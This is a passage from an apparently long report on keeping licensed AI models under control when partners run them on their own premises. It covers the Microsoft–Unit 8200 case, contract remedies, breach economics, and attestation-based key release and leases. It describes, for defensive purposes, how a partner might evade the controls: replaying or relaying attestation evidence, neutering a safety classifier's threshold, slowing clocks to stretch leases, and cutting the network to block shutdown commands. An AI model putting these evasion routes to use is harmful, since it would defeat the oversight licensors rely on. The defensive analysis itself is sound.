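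On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the journalists had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily guess, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians. The military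 denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. The firm and Microsoft worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

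By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Sources told the Guardian that it did so in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The collection totalled as much as 8,000 terabytes. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. An Israeli security official told AP that the cut-off did not damage the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

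In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties took the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and supplied internal Microsoft files, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). The council cited allegations by Microsoft employees and accused the company of helping to remove evidence from European data centres (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say*, 2025). Microsoft disputed the group's criticism of its inquiries. The commission told AFP that it was assessing the complaint (*Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025).

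In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation. Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes. The company then published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and had set up a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The Decoder points out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel.

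The two reviews used similar evidence, Microsoft's own staff and documents, but reached different results. This is most likely because by August the journalists had told Microsoft which unit, data centre and kind of file to look for. That suggests an audit clause should let a licensor act on outside tips, and that a partner's employees need a safe way to send them.

Microsoft also acted without reading any recordings. Its records showed heavy use of storage and AI services that fitted the allegations, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that this use complied with Microsoft's terms. A licence could likewise let the licensor suspend a service if the records look suspicious and the partner can't explain them. But the developer in the telecoms example would have no such records of its own, so it would first have to get them from the company.

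This one case can't show how often audits miss breaches. It became public because insiders talked to journalists. Other missed breaches stay hidden when nobody talks, as do breaches that an ordinary review catches and the parties settle quietly. Microsoft was also investigating itself and its own subsidiary, so the case is weak evidence of how an independent auditor with a right to inspect the customer would have done. And because nobody opened the files, Microsoft's evidence about their contents remains circumstantial.

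### Privacy duties and state secrets

Microsoft did not open the ministry's files because it promises all its customers that it will not look at their content in this type of investigation. Smith said both this promise and the ban on mass surveillance were based on privacy. They conflicted here because the promise to the ministry prevented Microsoft from checking whether the files contained millions of other people's calls.

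The telecoms company will have made similar promises to its customers, and its licence with the developer can't release it from them. It would have to write the auditor's access into each customer's contract. Data protection law may impose further limits. Prompts can contain names, addresses or medical details of people with no connection to the developer, and under European law an auditor needs a legal basis to read them. The toolkit's model privacy terms allow a provider to process personal data only as far as the agreement requires. A similar limit on auditors would favour small samples, but finding rare breaches takes large ones. The toolkit also lets a customer confine its data to a region such as the European Economic Area, so an auditor may have to go there to inspect it.

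The company could replace names with codes before the auditor reads anything. Each person would have to keep the same code throughout, so that the auditor could tell 1,000 questions about one person from one question about each of 1,000 people. The auditor might still be unable to check whether those people had consented or whether a court order covered them.

State secrecy is harder to work around because the government decides who may see the material. An auditor needs a security clearance to read a defence ministry's prompts, and even with one may not be allowed to tell the developer what they contained. Microsoft seems to have met a version of this problem, since one of its follow-up steps is to review how it manages employees' clearances in certain countries.

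A government may also arrange its computing so that foreigners cannot inspect it. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel under the government's Nimbus programme, partly to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to documents that +972 Magazine describes.

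If the telecoms company serves a defence or intelligence agency, the developer may therefore be unable to audit compliance with rule 4 for the customer most capable of mass surveillance. Even if the licence lets the developer approve or refuse such customers, approving one may mean accepting a certificate from an official the developer cannot question.

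## Termination, damages and liability: what a breach costs

A licensor that finds a breach can respond with anything from a warning to a lawsuit. The mildest responses need little proof and take effect quickly, while a claim for money may take years. The times below are rough because they depend on the contract and the court.

| Remedy | What the licensor must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
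| Warning | A reason for concern | A day |
| Suspension | Whatever the contract requires, often reasonable suspicion | Minutes if the licensor controls access; otherwise as long as the partner takes to obey |
| Termination | A serious breach, or one the partner failed to cure | Immediate, or after a cure period of perhaps 30 days |
| Return or destruction of weights | That the licence has ended | The contract's deadline, often some weeks |
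| Injunction | A breach or threatened breach, and harm that money would not repair | Days or weeks for a temporary order; a permanent one usually needs a trial |
| Damages | The breach, the loss it caused and the amount | Often years |
| Agreed damages | The breach | As for damages, but without an argument about the amount |
| Indemnity | A loss of the kind the clause covers | Usually until an outsider's claim ends |

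### Suspension and termination

Suspension suits a licensor that suspects a breach but cannot yet prove it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a customer for violating its policies. Under the wording quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic "will have no liability" for the customer's resulting losses. Without a term like this, a licensor that suspended an innocent licensee might owe damages.

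In the telecoms example, the licensor could carry out a suspension itself only if the machines needed a key that it could refuse. The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), a set of sample terms for English contracts, includes a "circuit-breaker" clause that lets a supplier stop an AI system whenever it reasonably considers this necessary, without paying compensation. According to the drafting notes, suppliers are likely to resist any duty to give notice first. The telecoms company would probably resist the whole clause, since a sudden stop could put it in breach of its own contracts with ministries.

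Termination permanently ends the partner's permission to use the model. Many contracts first give the partner time to cure the breach. This makes sense if the partner has installed the model on one more server than the licence allows, because it can wipe that server. It makes much less sense if the partner has already used the model for prohibited surveillance, which it cannot undo. A cure period also lets a partner break a rule until someone notices, then stop and keep the licence. A licensor can avoid this by offering time to cure only for a first, accidental breach.

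Some licences give the user no time to cure a breach. The French developer Mistral AI, for example, may terminate its research licence at any time if the user is in breach. The law can also set a deadline for the licensor. Henderson and Lemley describe California's AI Transparency Act, which requires certain developers to make their licensees preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A contract that promised 30 days to cure every breach would conflict with that duty.

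The partner may also contest the termination, as Alexi did when it asked a court to preserve its access to Fastcase's data. English courts can sometimes restore a right that someone has lost through a breach, such as a lease or a patent, if that person remedies the breach and pays compensation. The UK Supreme Court described this power in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). It is unclear whether the power covers a licence to run a model.

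### Certificates of destruction

After termination, the partner still has the files. The sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law require a customer to stop using the system at once, return every copy or irrevocably delete it, and certify in writing that it has done so.

Returning a digital file achieves little, because the sender can keep an identical copy. Deletion matters more, but the licensee's officer who certifies it may not know about a backup or a copy that an engineer made for testing. A careful licence would list the places where copies might exist, cover any versions the licensee has retrained, and still let the licensor audit after termination.

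Bridge and colleagues suggest giving an AI provider 30 days to certify that it has destroyed a customer's customised models, and a licensor could set a partner the same deadline. A false certificate at least gives the licensor a new claim. If the officer who signed it knew it was false, the claim may be for fraud, which a liability cap usually cannot limit.

### Injunctions and damages

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts are reluctant to order a party to perform a contract when money would be an adequate substitute. The UK Supreme Court explains that the claimant needs a legitimate interest in performance that goes beyond compensation. A threatened leak of model weights easily meets this test, because money can't make the weights secret again.

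The licensor has to learn of the leak in time to seek an injunction. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require partners with access to the weights to report any unauthorised disclosure immediately. Even a fast injunction binds only the people it names and those acting with them, so it may do little once strangers have copies. For a breach of rule 4, the licensor would have to explain what it stands to lose, probably its reputation, because mass surveillance mainly harms the people under surveillance.

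The same difficulty affects damages, which compensate the claimant for its own loss. Suppose the telecoms company pays $6.4 million a year for 64 servers. If it uses a 65th for a year, the licensor loses about $100,000 in unpaid fees. Mistral AI's terms for customers that run its products on their own infrastructure allow it to charge such fees if an audit reveals unauthorised use, or to order the destruction of unauthorised copies. A customer in breach also pays for the audit. But if the telecoms company uses one of its 64 paid servers for surveillance, no fees are unpaid. The licensor may have lost nothing that a court can put a price on, and contract law generally lets the company keep its profit from the breach.

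Proof is also hard when the partner holds the records. The Society for Computers & Law suggests that a customer might want a contract under which a supplier that fails to keep its training and testing records is presumed liable unless it can show otherwise. A licensor could ask for the same presumption against a partner that loses its logs. The society also runs a three-month adjudication scheme that covers software licences. One of its model clauses bars both sides from suing or starting arbitration until the adjudicator has decided.

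### Agreed damages and the rule against penalties

The parties can avoid arguing about the amount of damages by including a clause that sets the sum payable for each breach. English courts refuse to enforce such a clause if it is a penalty, which under the UK Supreme Court's test means that it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in getting the contract performed. A clause can deter breaches without being a penalty, but the innocent party has no proper interest in simply punishing the other. If experienced lawyers advised both sides and neither side dominated the negotiation, courts start from a strong presumption that the parties are the best judges of what is legitimate.

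The court drew on a 1915 case in which Dunlop had supplied tyres to a garage on terms that protected Dunlop's brand. These included a ban on resale to unapproved people and a minimum resale price (which would now be unlawful). The garage owed Dunlop £5 for each tyre, cover or tube it sold in breach. It sold below the minimum price and argued that the £5 was a penalty, because selling one tyre too cheaply caused Dunlop no direct loss. The House of Lords upheld the clause. Lord Atkinson, one of the judges, reasoned that Dunlop had a wider interest in preventing undercutting from disrupting its whole trading system.

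A licensor could make a similar argument for rule 3. A charge of, say, $500,000 for each month the company serves a barred customer would reflect the licensor's interest in controlling who gets the model. A flat $50 million for any breach, from mass surveillance to a late server inventory, would be much riskier, because the court in Dunlop's case treated a single sum for breaches of very different gravity as a sign of a penalty, though not a conclusive one. If the sum is found to be a penalty, the licensor cannot enforce the clause at all and has to prove its ordinary damages, which for rule 4 may be close to zero.

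Drafting can sometimes avoid the problem, because the English rule on penalties applies only to the consequences of a breach. A licence that allows extra servers at $200,000 each sets a price, and courts don't review whether prices are fair. But they look at substance over labels, so calling a penalty a price may fail. The technique is also a poor fit for rule 4, which bans mass surveillance, because it would let the licensee pay to carry it out.

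The governing law matters too. The UK Supreme Court notes that almost all major Western legal systems have some rule of this kind, though American law has its own variations. The Council of Europe has recommended letting courts reduce a manifestly excessive sum, which would be safer for a licensor than losing the clause.

### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Under Bridge and colleagues' version, the customer covers the provider's losses, including fines and legal fees, from prohibited uses and from what the customer's own customers do with the outputs, unless the provider's breach caused the loss. If people under surveillance by a ministry sued the developer, the telecoms company would have to pay under a similar clause, and the developer would not have to prove that the company knew about the ministry's project. But if nobody sues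 or fines the developer, it may have no losses to recover.

Liability caps, by contrast, limit damages. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude consequential losses such as lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The telecoms company would probably want a cap on its own liability too. Its licensor should be careful about both the cap and the exclusion, because lost profits may be most of its loss if the weights leak.

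Without exceptions, a liability cap lets the partner know in advance the most it could have to pay in damages for a breach. A licensor would therefore want exceptions for leaks, deliberate breaches of the acceptable-use policy, fraud and indemnities. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats legal caps and limited assets as two sources of the same problem, since both leave some of the harm uncompensated.

### When a breach pays

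These remedies determine what a partner risks by breaking the licence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they had spent their time and resources on something else. The offender's expected utility is

pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the cost of the punishment, Y is the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, and U is the value the offender places on each outcome. A risk-neutral partner cares only about the average amount of money, so this reduces to Y − pF. If a breach adds G to the partner's income, the condition given earlier for a profitable breach becomes

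G > pF.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a breach would earn the telecoms company $20 million, the contract caps damages at $15 million, and the rest of the licence is worth $25 million to the company. If the licensor catches the company, recovers the full $15 million and terminates the licence, the company's loss, F, is $40 million. The breach then loses money on average only if p, the probability of that outcome, is greater than one half.

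| What happens when the licensor discovers the breach | Total loss (F) | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays $15m and loses the $25m licence | $40m | Over 50% |
| Same, but near expiry, with the licence worth only $10m | $25m | Over 80% |
| Company pays $15m, cures the breach and keeps the licence | $15m | Even 100% is not enough |
| Company pays $15m and secretly keeps usable weights | $15m | Even 100% is not enough |

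In the last row, termination costs the company nothing because it can keep running the model. It ends up $5 million ahead even if the licensor is certain to discover the original breach. That result is somewhat too pessimistic, since a company that keeps the weights still loses updates and support, and its copy will fall behind newer models. If updates and support account for $10 million of the licence's value, F is $25 million and the chance of discovery must be above 80% to deter the breach. Keeping the weights after termination is also a second breach, which carries its own risk of discovery and may have no cap on damages.

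The calculation is too optimistic in other respects. The licensor must prove the breach as well as find it. If it has a 70% chance of doing each, p is 49%, and the breach is profitable even in the first row. Delay also helps the company. At an interest rate of 10%, $15 million paid four years from now costs about $10 million in today's money, which raises the chance needed to deter the breach from 50% to 57%.

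Removing the cap helps only if the licensor can prove a loss above $15 million. It probably can't prove that for surveillance, so it would need agreed damages. Becker points out that relying on heavy punishment instead of a high chance of conviction saves money on enforcement. In the telecoms example, a licensor with a one-in-ten chance of catching the company would need F to exceed $200 million. An English court might accept that breaches are hard to detect and that the licensor has a legitimate interest in deterring them, or it might see a sum ten times the company's gain as punishment.

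### Reputation, risk and partners out of reach

F can include damage to reputation. A telecoms company known for enabling mass surveillance could lose customers worth far more than the licence. Likewise, according to a Macmillan economics textbook, some people have more to lose than others in employment, family or reputation, and most would never consider stealing a car. But a reputation suffers only if the breach becomes public, and confidential settlements prevent that. Some ministries might even prefer a supplier that asks few questions.

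Companies may not be risk-neutral either. A 50% chance of losing $40 million and a 25% chance of losing $80 million have the same average cost, but a cautious company fears the second more. Becker shows that raising the punishment deters such offenders more than an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. He cites studies of seven American felonies which suggest that those offenders like risk. These studies are weak evidence about telecoms companies, although a sales manager who earns a bonus on a forbidden contract and would leave before any lawsuit might also act as if he liked risk.

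A partner may also be too poor to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. If the telecoms company signs through a subsidiary with $3 million in assets, a $15 million cap makes no difference, because the subsidiary can't lose more than it has. The simplest solution is a guarantee from the parent company.

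Minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance are two other options. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve behaviour but may also exclude some parties with few assets who ought to take part. Insurance tends to improve incentives if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and weakens them if it can't. An insurer would have about as much trouble as the licensor seeing what a ministry does with a model. A licensor could take a deposit instead, but the penalty rule can apply to deposits too.

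Other partners never come to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from inability to pay. A judgment from a California court is worth little against a company whose assets are all in a country that won't enforce it. Arbitration often helps, because most countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

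Licences are even harder to enforce against governments. A foreign state can often claim immunity from another country's courts. American and British law make exceptions for commercial dealings, but even a licensor that wins generally can't seize military equipment or other property that serves a public function. The licensor should ask for a written waiver of immunity that covers both the lawsuit and the collection of any award. The US government allows many contract claims against it for money, but a contractor generally can't get a court order forcing the government to perform. In the telecoms example, the licensor could still sue the company, unless the company is an arm of the state.

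The most serious omission from G > pF is harm to outsiders. If a ministry uses the model to find and imprison 200 dissidents, their suffering affects the inequality only if it leads to a payment by the partner. Becker's wider theory sets punishments by weighing the harm to society, whereas contract damages depend on the licensor's loss. No award can give the dissidents back their years in prison, so damages paid afterwards, however large, are a poor substitute for prevention.

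### The case for liability

Customers can be liable for breaches that nobody foresaw. The Society for Computers & Law's sample clauses require customers to use an AI system "responsibly and ethically" and to avoid damaging the supplier's reputation. The society warns that the first requirement is uncertain and may need more detail. But a court could apply it to a use that didn't exist when the parties signed, whereas a program can check only what someone has specified.

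Liability can also compensate people after prevention has failed. Contract damages normally go to the licensor, but victims may have their own claims under privacy or other laws, and an indemnity can pass the cost of those claims on to the partner responsible. In some legal systems, the licence could also let victims enforce rule 4 themselves. Few partners would agree to that, because they could face claims from thousands of people they have never dealt with.

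The other advantage of relying on the contract is that the licensor can use its judgement. Suppose a power cut disables one of the 64 servers and an engineer moves the model to a spare machine for two days to keep a hospital's service running. The company has broken rule 2. An automatic check would refuse the spare machine whatever the reason, but the licensor can hear the explanation and decide to do nothing. If it sued anyway, the unpaid fees for the two days would come to about $550.

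## How attestation decides whether a model key is released

Before the model can run on a machine, a key authority automatically checks whether that machine may have the key. The key authority is whoever runs the service that checks attestations and releases keys. Because a program does the checking, the licensor has to describe an acceptable machine in advance, precisely enough for the program to test.

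### From the licensor's build to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a model that runs on a customer's premises. In the telecoms example it would go like this:

1. The licensor builds and signs an image, a package containing the operating system, the program that runs the model and the safety classifier. It encrypts the weights, writes a release policy, and loads the key and the policy into a key service in the company's data centre.
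2. The company installs the approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It also switches on the protected mode of its GPUs, the processors that do most of the model's work.
3. The company starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, which runs in a trusted execution environment.
4. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
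5. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the main processor (the CPU) and the GPUs, along with the image's measurement. All of it is tied to the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and the policy.
7. The key service confirms who is asking and whether the verifier was satisfied, then sends the key over a secure channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

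The nonce prevents a replay. Without it, the company could record the evidence from a correctly configured server and send the recording from a server with altered software. A recording contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

An altered server could also pass the live nonce to an honest server and forward the honest server's reply. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company since renamed Irregular), describes a defence. The honest server creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in its signed evidence. The key service encrypts the model key with that public key. Only the honest server has the private key, so the altered server can't decrypt the model key it receives.

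The CPU and the GPUs must both supply evidence because the weights can pass through both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which the CPU decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. If the verifier checked only the CPU, the company could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights there. A GPU without a protected mode can also be attached to the CPU's protected environment, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

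The licensor can encrypt the weights with one key, then encrypt that key with a second key that stays in the key service. The server sends the encrypted key along with its evidence, and the service decrypts the key. This lets the licensor replace the second key without re-encrypting the weights, which can take up a terabyte or more for the largest models.

If anything fails to match, the server should get no key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* applies this rule to the evidence, the reference values, the policy and the supporting certificates. It also requires a log of attestations and key releases that leaves out prompts, responses and customer data. The licensor could learn from such a log that a 65th server had requested the key and been refused, and could follow this up under its audit right.

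### The roles in RFC 9334

Vendors use different names for the parts of this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, provides a common vocabulary in a 2023 document, RFC 9334.

| Role | What it does | In the telecoms example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that wants to run the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware, often with a certificate | The makers of the CPU and GPUs |
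| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The licensor for the image, the hardware makers for firmware |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues an attestation result | The verification service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key service |

The RFC also defines roles for the people who set the verifier's and the relying party's policies. A licensor needs to control both policies. If it wrote the key service's policy but the telecoms company maintained the reference values, the company could add an altered build to the approved list, and the key service would release the key to that build. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* avoids this problem by giving one key-release authority control of the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service's configuration.

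The key service can get the verifier's result in two ways. The server can send its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for a result. Alternatively, the server can get the result from the verifier and then present it to the key service. A result obtained the second way stays usable until it expires, even if someone alters the server in the meantime, so it should expire quickly.

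*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, applies the same vocabulary to AI models. It proposes a way to control the release of sensitive information about a model, which may include its weights. The draft presents this control as a complement to contracts.

### A release policy for the telecoms company

A policy for the invented licence might look like this:

```
RELEASE the model key to server S only if:
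    nonce           = the one just sent to S, unused, under 60 seconds old
    CPU signature   = valid, certificate not revoked
    GPU signatures  = valid, certificates not revoked
    protected mode  = on, for the CPU and every GPU
    debugging       = off
    firmware        is in the approved list
    image           is build 7 or build 8
    settings        = classifier on, blocking threshold 0.80
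    CPU identity    is in the list of 64 named servers
    date            is no later than 31 December 2027

IF every line holds:
    encrypt the key with S's temporary public key
    let S use it for 24 hours
OTHERWISE:
    send nothing and record the reason
```

The image line enforces most of rule 1. It covers the safety classifier because the classifier is part of the image, so removing it would change the measurement. To update the classifier separately, the licensor would have to store it in its own file with its own reference value.

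The settings need to be listed separately because a classifier can be present but block nothing. Suppose it scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. If a company could set the threshold to 1, the approved image would never block a prompt. NVIDIA therefore requires evidence of the launch configuration as well as the image.

Firmware updates make the policy laborious to maintain. When a chip maker fixes a security flaw, the company installs new firmware and the measurement changes. Unless the licensor has already approved the new version, the server's next key request fails. The licensor also has to remove old versions from the list, or the company could reinstall one with a known flaw. The policy above accepts two builds of the image so that the company can move its 64 servers from build 7 to build 8 gradually. The licensor can remove build 7 when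 the last server has moved.

For rule 2, the policy needs to identify individual machines. Processors of this kind generally hold a unique secret signing key, certified by the maker, that lets a key service tell one chip from another. The check does not cover location, so the company could move an approved server to another building and still pass. But if a technician replaced a broken CPU, the server would get no key until the licensor had added the new chip to the policy.

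The policy has no lines for rules 3, 4 and 5, because a processor cannot sign a statement about who a customer is or what the customer intends.

### Agreeing on the approved build

The telecoms company has its own reason to examine the image, because it must run someone else's sealed software inside its network and feed it government data. NVIDIA notes that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider. It suggests the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code. For the most sensitive deployments, they may still want a source review or an outside audit.

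Pattern Labs and Anthropic would make the source code available to every party. Whoever compiles the program could still add something after the review, so they prefer a reproducible build, which produces an identical file each time. The licensor and the company each compile the code and compare the results. If the files match, the company knows that the reference value in the policy belongs to the code it read. If a build isn't reproducible, the parties can use tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a third party to build the program and vouch for it.

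In the paper's design, the program can be this open because it is a generic loader, and the only secrets, the weights and the users' data, arrive later. A safety classifier is riskier to disclose, because anyone who can study it can look for prompts that evade it. The licensor could encrypt the classifier and release its key in the same way as the model's, but the company would then be running a component it could not inspect.

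### One-time release, leases and revocation

The simplest key service releases the key only when a server starts. The server then keeps the weights in protected memory until it shuts down. If the licensor suspends the company in March, a server started in February keeps running. The licensor can refuse the key only at the next restart, which a company expecting a refusal would avoid.

A key lease requires the server to renew it at intervals with a fresh attestation. If a renewal fails, the program in the image stops answering and erases the key. It should also erase the decrypted weights, since a server that has already loaded them no longer needs the key. The licensor relies on software in the partner's building to do this, but the attestation has confirmed that the server loaded the approved software, including the erasing code.

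A lease is harder to evade than an off switch that depends on a command from the licensor. A partner could block the command by unplugging the network cable, but doing that under a lease prevents renewal, so the model stops when the lease expires.

A longer lease lets the server keep working through longer outages, but it also lets a suspended company use the model for longer. Suppose a lease lasts L hours and the server renews it every r hours. If the connection fails, the server can keep working for at least L − r hours and at most L. The same limits apply if the licensor refuses to renew. With a 24-hour lease and hourly renewals, the server therefore keeps working through any outage shorter than 23 hours, and a suspended company can keep using the model for 23 to 24 hours.

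At 10 million sessions a year, the telecoms company handles about 27,000 a day, so up to 27,000 more sessions could run after a suspension under that lease. A 30-minute lease would reduce this to about 570, but any half-hour network failure would cut off every ministry the company serves.

A lease also needs a reliable clock. The partner controls the server's ordinary clock and could slow it so that a 24-hour lease lasts a week. Some processors have a protected counter that the partner can't change, and the program can check the time with the key service at each renewal.

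Revocation means withdrawing an approval before it expires. A licensor can withdraw approval from a faulty build, a single server or the whole company. A chip maker can revoke the certificates of processors whose signing keys have leaked. These steps don't affect a running server until it next requests a key or a renewal, so the length of its lease determines how long revocation takes.

### Where the key service runs

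The licensor must also decide where to put the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the first three locations below, and NVIDIA's flow uses the fourth.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor's account at the cloud company that hosts the model | May have built-in support for checking attestations | An intruder in the account can rewrite the policy |
| Licensor's own machine elsewhere | The hosting company cannot rewrite the policy | Needs an outside connection, and the licensor must build the checks correctly itself |
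| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the environment loses its memory on restart |
| Partner's premises | Works without the internet | The partner's staff may be able to change the policy or copy the key |

In the paper's example of the first weakness, an intruder takes over the licensor's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the weights. The intruder does not need to attack the protected hardware. According to the paper, models that need either of the top two of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND effectively require the third location.

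A key service on the telecoms company's premises has a similar weakness, except that the possible intruder is the company itself. NVIDIA assumes that the key-release authority applies the policy correctly, and lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not address. If the company's staff administered the service, the licensor would be relying on the company to enforce rules against itself. The licensor would do better to keep the administrator's credentials and store the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. Or it could run the key service in a separate trusted execution environment and check the service's attestation before loading the key.

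Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline by default for particularly risky models, and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives attackers fewer opportunities. It works well for one-time release but poorly for hourly leases, which need the service almost constantly.

### Networks with no outside connection

A key service on the same isolated network can still send nonces, check evidence and release keys. But until someone brings in an update, it has no record that a chip maker has revoked a certificate, or that the licensor has withdrawn a build or suspended the partner.

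The licensor can limit the delay by giving the local service an authorisation that expires after, say, 90 days, and sending each renewal on a disk. Even so, a suspended partner with the telecoms company's traffic could run about 2.5 million sessions in 90 days. A military customer may refuse any expiry date because the model could then stop during an operation. If the authorisation never expires, the licensor is in a similar position to Anthropic, which said in court that it could not shut down Claude on classified networks.

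### From prototype to product

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept that the company built with the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. A "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who can run it but cannot read the weights. The borrower starts a protected environment on an Intel processor, without the model in it. Once the environment passes attestation, the custodian's server sends it the whole model, rather than just a key, over an encrypted connection. This would be slow for a large model, because a terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, while a key is only a few dozen bytes.

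The custodian gives the borrower a budget of queries. Before answering each one, the protected environment checks with the custodian's server that the budget allows it, so the custodian can also see how much the borrower uses the model. In effect, this is a lease that lasts one query. The custodian can suspend use immediately by turning its server off, which makes all further queries fail. But the borrower depends heavily on that server. If it were down for 0.1% of the year, the model would be unavailable for almost nine hours.

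With usage reports of this kind, an auditor of the telecoms company could compare the company's log with a total from software the company could not alter. The total would not show the content of the queries.

Mithril Security demonstrated the system by running COVIDNet, a medical model, on a CPU, a much simpler setup than a frontier model spread across several GPUs. The company built the prototype on its BlindAI software, which it has since stopped maintaining, and has moved to a successor that supports GPUs.

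The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents design principles and a reference design, but no test results. It also doesn't cover the security of connections between GPUs. This is a substantial omission for the telecoms company, because the largest models don't fit on one GPU and data has to pass between several during the computation.

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. It is an open specification for the file that accompanies a set of encrypted weights and states who may unlock them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the accepted measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign the policy. The key service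 also keeps its own record of which manifest to accept. Otherwise a partner could write a permissive manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it as valid.

The manifest also provides for leases, which a server must renew on schedule or stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions that a program marking a lease as expired does not prove that the server erased anything from memory. He also points out that an approved measurement does not make software safe. If the approved program includes a function for exporting the weights, attestation will confirm that this function is present and unaltered.

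Siddique's public example shows how a measurement determines whether a key service releases a key. He asked for a key twice, first with an approved measurement and then with one representing modified software. The service released the key for the first request and refused the second, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so the example tests the policy's logic but not the protection of real weights.

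The specification is still a developer preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that all 91 of its public tests pass, but that they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the method works on real hardware, although OPAQUE did them itself. They cannot show whether the hardware is trustworthy, because an attacker who has extracted the signing key from the chip can also produce valid signatures.

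Pogorelec also reports that two independent builds of OPAQUE's software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. A partner could use the same kind of comparison to check that the program it runs matches the published code.

Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is the most mature of the four, since customers can already buy it. Its 30-minute shutdown rule works much like a short lease. Google can enforce such a strict limit partly because it controls the choice of server, the installation and the software. The telecoms company's licensor would need either a similar operation or a partner willing to meet its specifications. Google's permanently disconnected systems can't use a check that depends on contact with Google.

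### Cost and speed

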